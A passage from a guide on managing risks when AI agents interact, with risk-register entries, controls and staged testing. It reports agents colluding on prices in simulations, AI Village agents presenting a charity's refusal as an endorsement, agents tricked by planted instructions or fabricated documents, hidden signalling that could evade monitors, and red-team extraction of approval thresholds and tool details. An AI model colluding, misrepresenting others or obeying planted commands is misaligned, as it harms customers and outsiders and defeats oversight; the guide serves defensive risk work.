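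Microsoft built a larger simulated market for such experiments. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, negotiate and buy. The customers and businesses are synthetic. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller models such as GPT-4o were vulnerable to planted instructions in this market, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

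They then reduced the market to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between would benefit both. GPT-5.1 agents negotiated 1,000 times without special tactics, and every deal was between $4 and $8. The researchers next gave the buyer tactics from a pool of about 30,000 that a language model had generated from Wikipedia articles. Buyers invented a coffee treaty that capped the price, or claimed that their payment software couldn't go above $3, and some sellers then sold at a loss.

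A similar weakness has appeared outside a simulation. Huang, Payne and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report about an AI agent that ran a vending machine. Journalists gave the agent fabricated documents and said they needed free snacks for a company event. It gave snacks away and accepted deals that lost money. People deceived the agent in this case, but another agent could send the same messages to hundreds of machines.

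### What simulations can show about real markets

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions strengthen or weaken it, but not how often it occurs in real markets or how much customers lose. Two simulated sellers with fixed costs don't face new competitors, changing demand or customers who postpone a purchase. The result can also depend on the model and a few words in its instructions, and a firm may change either at any time.

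In March 2026, *AI and collusion*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), listed only a few studies of real markets alongside a larger body of theory and simulation. The most informative of them covers German petrol stations. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, margins rose in local markets with two competing firms after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the interaction between the two programs mattered, since software that simply helped a firm set better prices should have made some difference even when only one firm used it.

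Other research found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. But these studies examined earlier pricing software rather than agents built on language models. They make it more plausible that such agents could raise real prices, without showing that any have. The newer experiments with language-model agents have all used simulated markets.

### People who never joined the network

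The German drivers are the best-documented case of outsiders harmed by interacting software. They paid for the higher margins, although they had not chosen the software and probably didn't know it was setting the prices. A driver who compared two nearby stations could still miss the harm, because both prices had risen.

Outsiders can also lose time, as well as control over what others say about them. The AI Village agents presented a refusal from the charity Heifer International as an endorsement. The charity had never agreed to take part in the experiment, and it could not correct the agents' messages because it had not seen them.

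Heifer also had to refuse the same tool twice. Two replies are a small burden, but they show how a larger one can start. An agent can send another request with almost no effort, while each reply takes up a person's time. The same imbalance would affect volunteers who answer requests in their spare time. One charity's experience can't show how common this is, or how many requests it takes before people stop answering.

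A network of agents can do outsiders much more serious harm than sending them unwanted email. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, yet it had to defend its systems against hundreds of agents.

### Limits on negotiation and market data

A firm can have ordinary code enforce a minimum or maximum price, whatever its agent has agreed to. A minimum of $4 would have prevented the coffee seller's losses. It would also block some sensible deals, such as clearing old stock below cost, so a person should be able to approve exceptions. The agent may not need to know the limit, and it can't reveal the limit if it is never told.

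Competitors' agents should not have an open channel for discussing prices. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum report on a simulated auction, every model tested used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Closing the channel is easy, but it would also prevent rival builders, for example, from arranging to share a crane or prepare a legitimate joint bid. A narrower rule would allow messages about dates and equipment and send any message about prices to a person. This rule wouldn't prevent tacit collusion, which needs no messages.

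Restricting market data can weaken tacit collusion, because an agent can't quickly punish a price cut that it can't see. Suppose the two platform firms discover each other's price cuts after two months instead of one. A firm that undercuts then earns £3,000 twice before its rival responds, and keeping the high price pays only if p is at least 0.58, up from 0.33. However, the delay also keeps the rival from quickly matching a discount, so customers may lose some of the competition that the rule was meant to protect.

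A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to adopt this control voluntarily. It may do so to reduce its legal risk, but customers can't rely on that.

### Quotas and delays

A quota of four units for each of the five agents would have prevented the overuse of the server, but it would also have stopped an agent with a large video to process from using capacity that a text agent didn't need. Agents could lend each other their unused shares, though the queue experiment shows that two agents may use such favours to exclude a third. A safer design returns unused capacity to a common pool and distributes it by a fixed rule.

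Random delays spread out repeated requests well, as in the crane example, because few tasks suffer from a wait of several minutes. They do more harm when agents need to act at the same time, such as to close a road while moving a crane. Urgent requests could skip the delay, but the software should decide which requests are urgent, because each agent has a reason to call its own request urgent.

### Monitoring results and hearing complaints

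As well as checking each agent, a firm should compare its agents' total requests with capacity, and its own prices with its costs. If its margin rises steadily while its costs stay flat and its rivals' prices rise in step, somebody should investigate. This pattern doesn't prove collusion, since a shortage can also cause it. An automatic block on price rises could therefore stop suppliers from responding to a shortage, and may leave customers with nothing to buy.

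Supervision of individual pricing decisions has had mixed results. In a simulated two-seller market, Anto and Vazquez's *Oversight is Not Compliance* compared logging the agents' decisions, giving the agents one chance to revise them, and vetoing them. The veto moved Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while the chance to revise moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three measures. A firm therefore has to test supervision again when it changes models. Testing is also harder for a firm than it was for the researchers, who could calculate the competitive price for their simulated market.

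Agents might also coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary messages, so a firm shouldn't rely only on reading their messages. Even good monitoring of results covers only the firm's own agents and the prices it can see, so monitoring the whole market requires data from other firms.

People outside the network may notice harm that none of these measures detects, but they need a way to report it. Every message an agent sends to a stranger should name the agent's principal and give a contact address that a person reads. When someone asks not to hear from the firm again, the software should block further messages from all the firm's agents. A shared contact list could also have spared Heifer the second request. When someone complains about a false claim, the firm should correct it in the agents' notes and with everyone who received it.

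A strict block can also stop messages that people need, such as a warning about a crane over their street, so the firm should allow a few kinds of essential notice. Competitors could file false complaints to disrupt the firm's business, so a person should review complaints before the firm imposes any lasting restriction beyond stopping messages to the complainant.

British regulators have begun to address part of this problem in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement about personal AI agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators want businesses to consider who is responsible when something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. Heifer wasn't a consumer in this sense, because it had bought nothing and no agent was acting for it. It couldn't have used a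 complaint route that requires a customer account or an order number.

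## Writing down each risk and choosing its controls

No firm can guard against every failure that might arise when its agents interact with other people's. It has to decide which failures to act on and record those decisions so that someone else can check them. Each risk entry records the decisions about one possible failure. It has seven fields: condition, mechanism, consequence, controls, owner, test and residual risk (the risk that remains once the controls are in place).

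### The fields of a risk entry

Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text and doesn't mention where the contractor is flying from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

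The condition is that the two agents exchange requests in free text, which can go on for years without causing trouble. The mechanism is the booking agent's guess about the missing airport, and the consequence is an expensive ticket that the contractor can't use. Separating the three shows where a control could act. A form with a required field for the airport prevents the guess, while a fare with free cancellation limits the damage afterwards.

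Reid and colleagues call these prevention and recovery controls. They add foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, which other controls depend on, and assurance activities, which check that the controls work. If six entries rely on the same log, a gap in it weakens all six, so the log deserves its own entry.

The owner should be a person who can change the controls and stop the agents. If the field lists only a department, everyone there may assume a colleague is dealing with the problem.

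The test field should give the date of the test and list the versions tested. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. They also argue that the evidence may expire when somebody changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow, so the field should also list which changes will lead the firm to repeat the test.

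Residual risk is better stated as a number or a plain description of what can still happen than as "low", which nobody can check. In the flight example, the description could be "somebody can still type the wrong airport into the form".

Draft guidance from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 1997) set a good standard for writing of this kind. Readers should clearly understand the threats, the ways to reduce them and the risks that remain. A firm can test an entry by giving it to someone who had no part in writing it and asking what could still go wrong.

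### Five assurances rewritten

Suppose a company runs a service that books venues for meetings, weddings and concerts. Its enquiry agent asks customers what they need, its search agent compares venues and negotiates, and its booking agent places the orders. The venue has an agent of its own, which is a counterparty. The booking agent pays deposits through a payment service, which is ordinary software that another firm runs. A customer planning a conference asks whether all this is safe and hears five assurances. All of them may be true. (The company and its figures are invented.)

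"Every agent was tested" leaves out whether anyone tested the agents together, and with which venue. The company could write instead:

> We tested our three agents with the venue's agent in March. If the venue changes its agent, ours may mistake a provisional offer for a confirmed one, and guests could arrive at a locked hall. Our booking agent therefore waits for a confirmation code. Tomasz, our lead engineer, repeats the test after every change the venue tells us about, but it may not tell us about all of them.

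"Messages are signed" could refer to two different things. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, distinguish between protecting a connection and protecting the message itself. A protected connection carries an email safely from one machine to the next, but it generally identifies only the machine, and the email is unprotected once it reaches the mailbox. A signature on the email itself identifies the sender, and the recipient can later prove this to somebody else. The company should explain which kind of protection it has and what that leaves open:

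> The venue's agent signs each offer, so we can prove what it offered. But if the agent quotes last year's price, the venue may refuse to honour the deal and the customer may have to pay more. Our software compares each offer with the venue's published prices. Ines, who manages our venue contracts, also checks twenty offers a month against the final bills. We can't check special prices that the venue doesn't publish.

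With "a human approves", the customer needs to know how many requests that person sees and how often they catch a mistake:

> Ruth, our operations manager, approves every deposit above $1,000, about twelve a day. Nobody reviews smaller deposits. She works from a summary that software builds directly from the order. If she misses a wrong date, the customer could lose the deposit. Her manager, Colin, plants two false orders a week among the real ones, and last month she caught seven of the eight.

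"Several agents agreed" needs a count of sources:

> Three copies of our search agent check each hall's capacity, but they use the same model and read the same web page, so we count them as one source. If the page is wrong, a customer could invite 150 people to a hall licensed for 120. Ines checks the licence for events of more than 100 people. We rely on the web page alone for smaller events. Every quarter, Ines tests the agents on ten halls whose pages contain known errors.

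"We have had no incidents" means little without the number of bookings. Pan and colleagues point out that a count of incidents isn't a rate unless somebody also records exposure, such as task-hours or tool calls. If the service has made 300 bookings and duplicates 0.5 per cent of orders on average, it still has a 22 per cent chance of having seen no duplicates at all. The company may also have had incidents that nobody noticed, so it should explain how it looked:

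> We compared all 300 payments so far with the venue's records and found no duplicates. If replies get slower as we grow, the booking agent may order twice and charge the customer twice. Tomasz repeats the comparison every week, and we refund any duplicate within a day. We don't know how often duplicates will occur at 4,000 bookings a month.

### A technical entry: duplicate bookings

By the time the service handles 4,000 bookings a month, the company has found the duplicates. They affect 0.5 per cent of orders, and each costs $180 in refunds and fees.

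| Field | Duplicate bookings |
|---|---|
| Condition | Replies from the venue's agent or the payment service sometimes arrive late or not at all, and the booking agent can send an order again |
| Mechanism | The first order succeeds but the reply goes astray. The booking agent treats the silence as a failure and orders again |
| Consequence | The customer pays two deposits, and the company loses $3,600 a month |
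| Controls | Software gives each confirmed order a unique number. If the number arrives again, the venue and the payment service return the first result. An hourly comparison of payments with orders looks for any duplicates that remain |
| Owner | Tomasz, lead engineer |
| Test | In a test copy of the whole system, cut the connection just after an order goes out and count the bookings. Repeat after any change to the booking agent, the venue's agent or the payment service |
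| Residual risk | About two duplicates a month, costing $360 |

The figures come from multiplying the number of orders, the share duplicated and the cost of each duplicate:

4,000 × 0.5% × $180 = $3,600

4,000 × 0.05% × $180 = $360

Agents are especially prone to this failure. They retry after timeouts and unclear results, and may also resend a request because their plan has changed, according to *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026), an individual internet draft. The draft recommends request numbers like the one in the table, which engineers call idempotency keys.

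If the booking agent makes up a new number for each attempt, the venue will see two separate orders. If software builds the number from the customer's name and the date, a customer who wants two rooms will get only one. Ordinary code should therefore create the number once, when the customer confirms an order.

Gaikwad also advises providers to document how long they keep each number. If the venue keeps numbers for only a day and the agent retries Friday's order on Monday, the venue will make a second booking. The venue should reject an order that reuses a number with different contents. It also shouldn't store a temporary error as the final answer, because then the retry could never succeed.

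An average works reasonably well here because the losses are small, frequent and similar, but it is less useful if many orders fail together. An outage at the payment service could leave a hundred orders unanswered in one afternoon. Without the numbers, duplicating all of them would cost $18,000, or five months' normal losses.

### An operational entry: spending overnight

The company can't usefully estimate how often its booking agents might start paying for things nobody wants, because this has never happened. For a rare and severe loss like this, it can instead calculate the most it could lose before somebody stops the agents.

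| Field | Unwanted deposits overnight |
|---|---|
| Condition | Eight copies of the booking agent run all night, each able to spend $500 an hour, and nobody reads alerts between midnight and six |
| Mechanism | A faulty update makes the copies pay deposits for cancelled events. The alerts wait until morning |
| Consequence | A loss of up to $24,000, and venues that stand empty |
| Controls | The payment service enforces each copy's limit, and other software prevents a ninth copy from starting. Alerts ring the phone of a person on call, who can stop every copy without asking anyone |
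| Owner | Ruth, operations manager |
| Test | Once a month, set off a false alert at an unannounced hour and time how long it takes until all eight copies have stopped |
| Residual risk | Up to $4,000 each time, if the person on call stops the copies within an hour |

The ceiling is the number of agents multiplied by the hourly limit and the hours until they stop:

8 × $500 × 6 = $24,000

8 × $500 × 1 = $4,000

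The hours have to include the time it takes to notice the problem and then stop the agents. If the person on call wakes after an hour and needs another thirty minutes to find the right login, the ceiling is $6,000.

A shared limit might be a better control than the phone. If the payment service allowed the eight copies only $1,000 an hour in total, the company could lose at most $6,000 in six hours, even if nobody woke up. But the limit would turn away customers on a busy evening, so the company might apply it only at night.

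Converting the ceiling into an average would hide the problem. A $24,000 failure that happened once in ten years would average $200 a month, far less than the duplicates originally cost, but it could still bankrupt a company with $15,000 in the bank.

The ceiling holds only if software outside the model enforces the limits used to calculate it. If agents can start more copies of themselves, there could be more than eight. The calculation also covers only spending, so it leaves out other harms, such as agents sending a customer's guest list to the wrong venue.

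### A social entry: too many holds

| Field | Holds that keep other people out |
|---|---|
| Condition | Venues let agents hold a date for 48 hours free of charge, and several booking services want the same popular dates |
| Mechanism | The search agent holds three venues for each customer, and rival services do the same. The venues' agents read the holds as demand and raise prices, so the services' agents start holding dates earlier |
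| Consequence | Choirs and charities that book by phone find no free dates, although many of the halls will stand empty. Customers pay more |
| Controls | The search agent holds one venue at a time, for four hours. The company asks venues not to count holds as demand when they set prices |
| Owner | Ines, venue contracts |
| Test | Run the search agent alongside copies that play rival services. In use, track the share of holds that become bookings, and ask a sample of venues how many callers they turned away |
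| Residual risk | About 1,300 days of unused holds a month, plus whatever rival services hold |

If the search agent places three holds for each of 4,000 monthly bookings, 8,000 holds a month go unused. At two days each, they block 16,000 days across all the venues. Suppose the agent still tries three venues for each customer, but holds them one after another for four hours each. The unused holds then block about 1,333 days (8,000 × 4 ÷ 24). The drawback of this control is that a customer who needs a manager's approval may lose a date because the hold is shorter.

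None of the harm to the choirs appears in the company's accounts. If the company ranked its entries by what they cost it, this one would come last, however badly it affected people outside. The consequence field should therefore record harm in a unit that matters to the people harmed, in this case the number of days on which the choirs couldn't book.

### Choosing controls in order

Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each failure but leave the choice to the firm, because it depends on the potential harm, the cost and the use. One workable order is to ask first whether the firm can remove the link, then whether it can narrow the agent's authority, and then how to prevent the failure, detect it and repair the damage. Removal comes first because a link that doesn't exist can't fail. The later steps depend on more things going right. A refund, for example, requires somebody to notice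 the mistake, find the customer and have the money.

The enquiry agent reads text from strangers and has no reason to reach the payment service, so the company can remove the link between them. The company also has to check for indirect routes, because planted text could still reach the payment service through the search and booking agents.

The booking agent does need to pay, so the company can't remove its link to the payment service, but it can limit the agent's authority to use it. The company can have the service pay only registered venues, and only the deposit on an order that a customer has confirmed. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account.

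The request number prevents most duplicates within that authority, the hourly comparison detects others, and a refund repairs the damage. The company should arrange the refund beforehand by getting the venue to agree to cancel duplicates free of charge. The comparison should use the payment service's own statement. If it used the company's order records, an order missing from them could escape both the request number and the comparison.

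The order isn't a strict rule. Every link exists because somebody wanted it, and removing one may do more harm than the failure would. When losses are small and easy to reverse, going straight to repair can be sensible. Suppose another check would eliminate the last two duplicates a month, saving $360, but cost $900 to run. The company would do better to refund those two customers quickly.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

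Somebody has to decide whether losing $360 a month, or $4,000 on a bad night, is acceptable. That person should control the budget that would pay for the loss and have the power to disconnect the application. Tomasz can estimate the number of duplicates, but he shouldn't approve his own estimate. Colin could have the authority to accept losses of up to $5,000, and the managing director could decide on anything larger.

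Neither of them can accept a loss on somebody else's behalf. If the venue has to bear part of the cost of duplicates, it needs to agree to this, preferably in the contract. The choirs haven't agreed to anything. The company can reduce the harm to them and give them a way to complain, but the managing director's signature doesn't make the remaining harm acceptable to them.

Approving an agent is also harder than approving ordinary software. According to Reid and colleagues, risk assessors have to approve a system without a full list of what it might do, and many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't approve them. Firms usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits a conventional assessment, which also rules out some uses. Reid and colleagues mention that assessors could instead approve each of the agent's plans, or that a firm could treat the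 agent like an apprentice and let it build up a record over time. But nobody can hold an agent accountable the way they could an apprentice, so a person has to remain responsible.

A ceiling avoids part of this difficulty. Colin knows the booking agents can't spend more than $4,000 in an hour, even if he doesn't know everything they might do. He needs other limits for harm that isn't measured in money, such as a list of the only customer details the agents can send to a venue.

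The acceptance should lapse on a set date, or earlier if a change makes the test evidence out of date. Some findings mean that the application should not connect at all until somebody has dealt with them:

- An agent has information that no link on the map could have given it.
- Nobody can calculate a ceiling, because the agents can start copies without limit or the spending limit exists only in their instructions.
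- The ceiling is more than the firm could pay.
- The agents run at times when nobody with authority to stop them is on duty.
- An essential control depends on a counterparty that hasn't agreed to it.
- Serious harm could fall on outsiders, and nobody could undo it.
- No one with the necessary authority is willing to accept the residual risk in writing.

A smaller connection is often still possible. For example, the search agent could read venues' prices while a person places the orders. The firm should also compare the application with what it would replace. If clerks taking bookings by phone duplicate 1 per cent of orders, the agents were an improvement even before the request number was added. The comparison is less favourable to the agents for the overnight failure, because the clerks do not work after six.

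### What to tell users, counterparties and the public

Before customers commit to anything, they need to know that agents will act for them, what the agents can agree to, how long the cancellation period is and whom to contact. "Check your statement for a second deposit, and we will refund it within a day" is more useful to most customers than a duplicate rate of 0.05 per cent.

The venue needs more detail, including what each message field means, how long a request number has to last and whom to call at night. Knowing which company's model the agents use would also help, because firms with similar models may make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues note that a firm can't see which models its counterparties use unless their agreement requires disclosure.

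People outside the network mainly need to know who is responsible for the agents and how to complain. The company can also publish its incidents, provided it includes the number of bookings, because two duplicates in 4,000 bookings is a much better record than two in 40.

Internet standards offer a precedent for this kind of disclosure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards in a series called RFCs, and every RFC must have a section on security considerations. These sections were historically weak, according to the abstract of Rescorla and Korver's guidelines for writing them, so requiring the section evidently did not make its contents useful. The guidelines remain part of *BCP 72*, the IETF's best current practice on the subject. Nir and Westerlund (2016) drafted a revision, but it expired the following year.

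Rescorla and Korver require authors to describe which attacks a protocol is open to, which it protects against, and which are out of scope and why. Authors also have to state what the security of any login method depends on, and should describe the residual risk to users and operators. If the protocol runs over another, secure one, they have to explain what protection this provides. By the same standard, the booking company would have to explain what protection Agent2Agent provides, not just say that its agents use it.

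Authors must also consider use across the whole internet, partly because people often connect protocols designed for closed networks to open ones. The same applies to an agent that a firm built for its own staff and later opened to customers. A worked example about email covers a nontechnical failure, in which the protocol can't distinguish spam from other mail because the distinction is "almost entirely social".

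*Agent Considerations* (Steele and Birkholz, 2025) proposes a new section mainly to help coding agents turn a standard into software, although the section sounds like an equivalent for agents. The proposal would move descriptions of attacks specific to agents from the security section to the new one. This seems unwise, since an engineer who read only the security section would miss them. The proposal also has no comparable requirement to describe residual risk.

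Their sample section consists of one planted instruction, which tells an agent to ignore its earlier instructions and draw a unicorn. This may be a joke, but it shows that anyone who can edit a disclosure can add commands for the agents that read it. Steele and Birkholz recommend screening documents for such commands before giving them to an agent.

The proposal by Steele and Birkholz has no official standing. The IETF lists it as an individual submission from November 2025 that expired in May 2026. *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was still an active draft in October 2026, but it is also an individual submission. For now, a firm would do better to follow the structure of the 2003 guidelines and add its operational and social failures.

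Disclosure can also help attackers. Many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's red team depended on first extracting details of how the system worked. These included the names and input formats of tools, the structure of the agent's instructions, how to reach its memory, and the rules for when a person must approve an action. If the booking company published its $1,000 threshold, an attacker would know to ask for deposits of $990.

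But the red team often got these details just by asking the agent, so a firm can't count on keeping them secret. The email guidance that Rescorla and Korver reproduce includes an old dispute about whether servers should announce their software version. Those in favour argued that it is far better to secure a server than to hope its weaknesses stay hidden. This argument is weaker for agents, because an administrator can usually fix a known flaw in an email server, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

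A reasonable compromise is to publish what people need in order to protect themselves, and withhold what would mainly help someone get past a check:

| Publish | Share privately with counterparties | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the agents, and how to complain | Emergency contacts | Logins and keys |
| What the agents can commit a customer to, and how to cancel | Meanings of message fields, and rules for request numbers | Agents' full instructions, and internal tools and their input formats |
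| That a person reviews some payments | Which company's model the agents use | Exact approval thresholds and alert rules |
| Known kinds of failure and what remains of each | Test results for the shared links | Details of how to exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Incidents, with the number of bookings | Records of incidents that affected the counterparty | Other customers' data in those records |

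An independent assessor should be able to see most of the last column, apart from the keys and customers' data. Otherwise a firm could use the column to hide the fact that some controls don't exist. The firm should also assume that attackers will eventually learn what the column contains. If a control would stop working once they did, the firm should note this in the residual risk field.

Withholding a fact is different from giving a false impression. The email guidance lets a server refuse to check whether an address exists, but forbids it from replying as if it had checked. The booking company can likewise decline to publish its approval threshold, but it shouldn't let customers believe that a person reviews every payment.

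Unrepaired flaws are the hardest case, because the people who could be harmed may need to know before a repair is ready. The company should tell an affected venue immediately and privately, and tell customers as soon as they can do something about it, such as paying the venue directly. It should also set a date for publishing the remaining details, so that it can't keep the flaw secret by never finishing the repair.

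## Testing the whole network before and during use

Even if the booking company tests every risk entry separately, it may not know how its application behaves once all the parts work together. If it connects its own agents, the venue's agent and the payment service step by step, it will find most failures before they become expensive and have fewer places to look for each cause.

### Five stages and when to stop

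| Stage | What the company runs | What stops it from moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 200 requests, including incomplete and hostile ones | An agent attempts something outside its permissions |
| Each pair | Every pair that the map links, with missing fields, ambiguous dates and repeated messages | An agent acts on a wrong date, price or number of guests without asking |
| The whole network in isolation | All the agents with their memory and controls, a test copy of the payment service and several weeks of simulated orders | A deliberate fault causes a wrong payment, or an agent keeps working after a shutdown |
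| A small live trial | 50 real bookings a week, with a person checking every deposit before it goes out | A kind of failure appears that the isolated tests never produced |
| Gradual expansion | Twice as many bookings every fortnight, reaching 4,000 a month after about ten weeks | Failures, costs or the reviewers' queue exceed a limit that the company set beforehand |

Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar progression and advise investigating whenever the results of a new stage contradict those of an earlier one. When the booking company stops, it finds the cause, fixes it and starts again from the earliest stage that the fix affects.

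Tomasz should write the stopping conditions before he sees any results, because most failures look tolerable in the week before a launch. Someone else should apply them. Reid and colleagues point out that looking for weaknesses conflicts with meeting a delivery date, so testers need to be either independent of the developers or rewarded for finding problems.

The isolated network has to use the same models, instructions, tools and controls as the live one. According to Reid and colleagues, rewording an instruction or adding a tool effectively makes a different agent. They suggest rewording the instructions slightly, without changing the meaning, to see whether the network behaves differently. If it does, a good result may have depended on the particular wording. The test runs should also be long, because a new copy starts with an empty memory, whereas the agents that Microsoft Research attacked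 had weeks of past conversations.

The live trial may go better than normal use because people watch it more closely. They can hide coordination problems by correcting them. If Ruth fixes three wrong dates in the first 50 bookings, the network has failed three times, even if no customer noticed. Before expanding, the company should run the network for a few weeks with only the checks it plans to keep.

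Reid and colleagues suggest using a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and use. If 0.5 per cent of simulated orders fail and the factor is four, the company plans for 2 per cent. Nobody knows the right factor in advance, but the company can check it in the live trial. If 8 of the first 200 real bookings fail, the rate is 4 per cent and the factor should have been eight.

### Deliberate faults

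Ordinary test orders rarely create the conditions in which a network fails, so testers create them deliberately. Engineers call this fault injection. The useful result is whether the network contains the fault, spreads it or repairs it:

| Fault | Contained | Spread | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search agent is missing | Orders wait, and customers hear about the delay | The enquiry agent invents a venue | A replacement starts and completes each waiting order once |
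| The payment service replies ten minutes late | The booking agent places no further orders | The agent pays again and books a second hall | The agent looks up the first payment and continues |
| The venue's agent says that a hall holds 150 people, but its web page says 120 | The order stops | The customer invites 150 people | The search agent obtains the licence and corrects the figure |
| A false message says that the customer has cancelled | Nothing happens until a person looks | The company releases the hall and tells the caterer | The enquiry agent asks the customer, and the order continues |

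A simple count of completed bookings would treat the second and third columns alike, since the booking fails in both.

Recording the step at which a repair fails also helps. Suppose testers introduce the contradictory capacity into 100 orders that the network can otherwise complete. The network detects the contradiction in 80, finds the right figure in 60 and completes 50 bookings correctly. The company needs better detection for the 20 contradictions that the network missed. The ten bookings that failed after the network found the right figure have some other problem, perhaps that the checking took so long that someone else booked the hall.

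Each run with an inserted fault needs a matching run without it, because agents fail at some tasks anyway. Testers also have to confirm that the fault reached its target. In the main experiment of *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 318 of 16,200 planned faults never did. Counting those runs as survivals would have made the systems look more robust than they were. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can insert faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, and keeps matching records of normal and faulty runs, but people have to compare the records.

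### What two fault-injection studies found

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tried 15 kinds of fault on three systems. MetaGPT writes programs through a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, with one agent judging another's answers. Camel uses two agents to shop online. Each system ran on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3, both now old, and attempted each task once per fault. The table shows some of the results for two of the systems, as a share of the tasks that each could complete without a fault:

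| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |
| A plan that nobody can carry out | 44% (DeepSeek-V3), 56% (GPT-5) | Over 89% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions from the user | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent without checking | 0% | 71% (DeepSeek-V3), 6% (GPT-5) |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the stronger model did much worse in Table-Critic because it followed the corrupted order. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the order and checked the answer anyway. The gap is too large to be chance across several hundred tasks, but it comes from one system and two models. That is still enough reason to repeat this test after moving to a better model.

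The scores for vague instructions are harder to interpret. One fault replaced a request to sort by revenue with a request to organise the data appropriately, and no network could reliably recover the original request without asking the user. Jia and colleagues also record a defensive response in every run with the order to trust, including runs where agents accepted the false information, so their detection rates don't show how often agents noticed a fault.

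In more than 29,000 runs, Zhou and colleagues dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents, or replaced them with old ones. The runs covered 100 tasks in areas such as shopping, programming and office work, with three models and three arrangements of agents. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect in the main experiment, 80.2 per cent ended in failure. That figure is high partly because some tasks required the final answer to rest on the evidence that should have arrived, so a correct answer without it counted as a failure.

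The results on warnings matter more for a firm deciding what to monitor. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share of such silent failures was 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing, and zero when the final handoff of evidence never arrived. A missing message usually stops the work, but agents may carry on with an incomplete one.

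The arrangement in which evidence reached the final agent by two routes completed 53 per cent of the tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3 per cent in the other two arrangements. The second route made almost no difference when the fault occurred before the routes divided. Switching to the two-route arrangement rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failures, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

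Zhou and colleagues also tested a repair that checked the evidence and fetched it again if something was wrong. It fixed all 18 runs when the fault occurred once, but none of 18 when the same fault also affected the replacement evidence. Testers who introduce a fault only on the first attempt will therefore overestimate how well a network recovers.

The two studies seem to disagree about how harmful communication faults are, but they tested different faults. In *MAS-FIRE*, where communication faults were the least harmful kind, Jia and colleagues repeated or misdirected messages without changing their content. They could do this only in MetaGPT, where ordinary code removes duplicates. Zhou and colleagues removed information. Arrangements with the same name can also differ. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, a hierarchical arrangement lost 5.5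 per cent of its performance when agents made mistakes, while two other arrangements lost 10.5 and 23.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy did as badly as their simple chain, but it had only one route for the evidence.

Even within one arrangement, the effect depends on the task. Altered content caused 99.6 per cent of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1 per cent of programming tasks. A firm can take its list of faults from these studies, but it has to measure their effects on its own tasks.

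### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the company sends 300 orders through the isolated network and none fails. If p is the true failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it one time in twenty is given by:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

At 95 per cent confidence, the test rules out failure rates above about 1 per cent. But a rate of 1 per cent would still mean 100 failures in 10,000 orders. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show whether it is.

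Dividing three by the number of clean runs approximates the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs. If order 212 fails and Tomasz fixes the fault, he can't just repeat that order and claim 300 successes, because the fix has produced a new version whose count starts at zero.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but agent runs often are not. They may share a memory, so that one bad note affects every later order, or they may all use the same model during the same quiet period. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 different orders, each repeated ten times. If an order either always succeeds or always fails, the company has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1 to 9.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by grouping repeated runs of a task when they calculate uncertainty.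 A test with no failures can't show how alike the repeats are, because there are no failures to compare. It is safer to test 300 different orders and repeat only those that fail, to investigate why.

The test runs may not be representative either. Suppose 5 per cent of real customers want several rooms for a wedding, and the network gets 10 per cent of these orders wrong. It would fail on 50 of every 10,000 orders, but a test without weddings would miss all of these failures. Test customers also tend to answer questions promptly and stick to one request.

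Deliberate faults can get more out of 300 runs. Suppose the venue's agent contradicts its web page in one order in 200. If the network handles 300 different contradictions correctly, the company can put the failure rate from this cause at no more than about one order in 20,000:

0.5% × 1% = 0.005%

This works only if the company knows how often such contradictions occur and if its invented ones resemble the real ones. It also doesn't cover other causes.

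### Testing the people and the emergency controls

Ruth caught seven of the eight false orders that Colin planted last month. With only eight orders, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 47 per cent to almost 100. If she caught 91 of 104 over a year, the range would narrow to roughly 80 to 93 per cent. Ruth should know that Colin plants errors, but not when. Software must block each false order even if she approves it.

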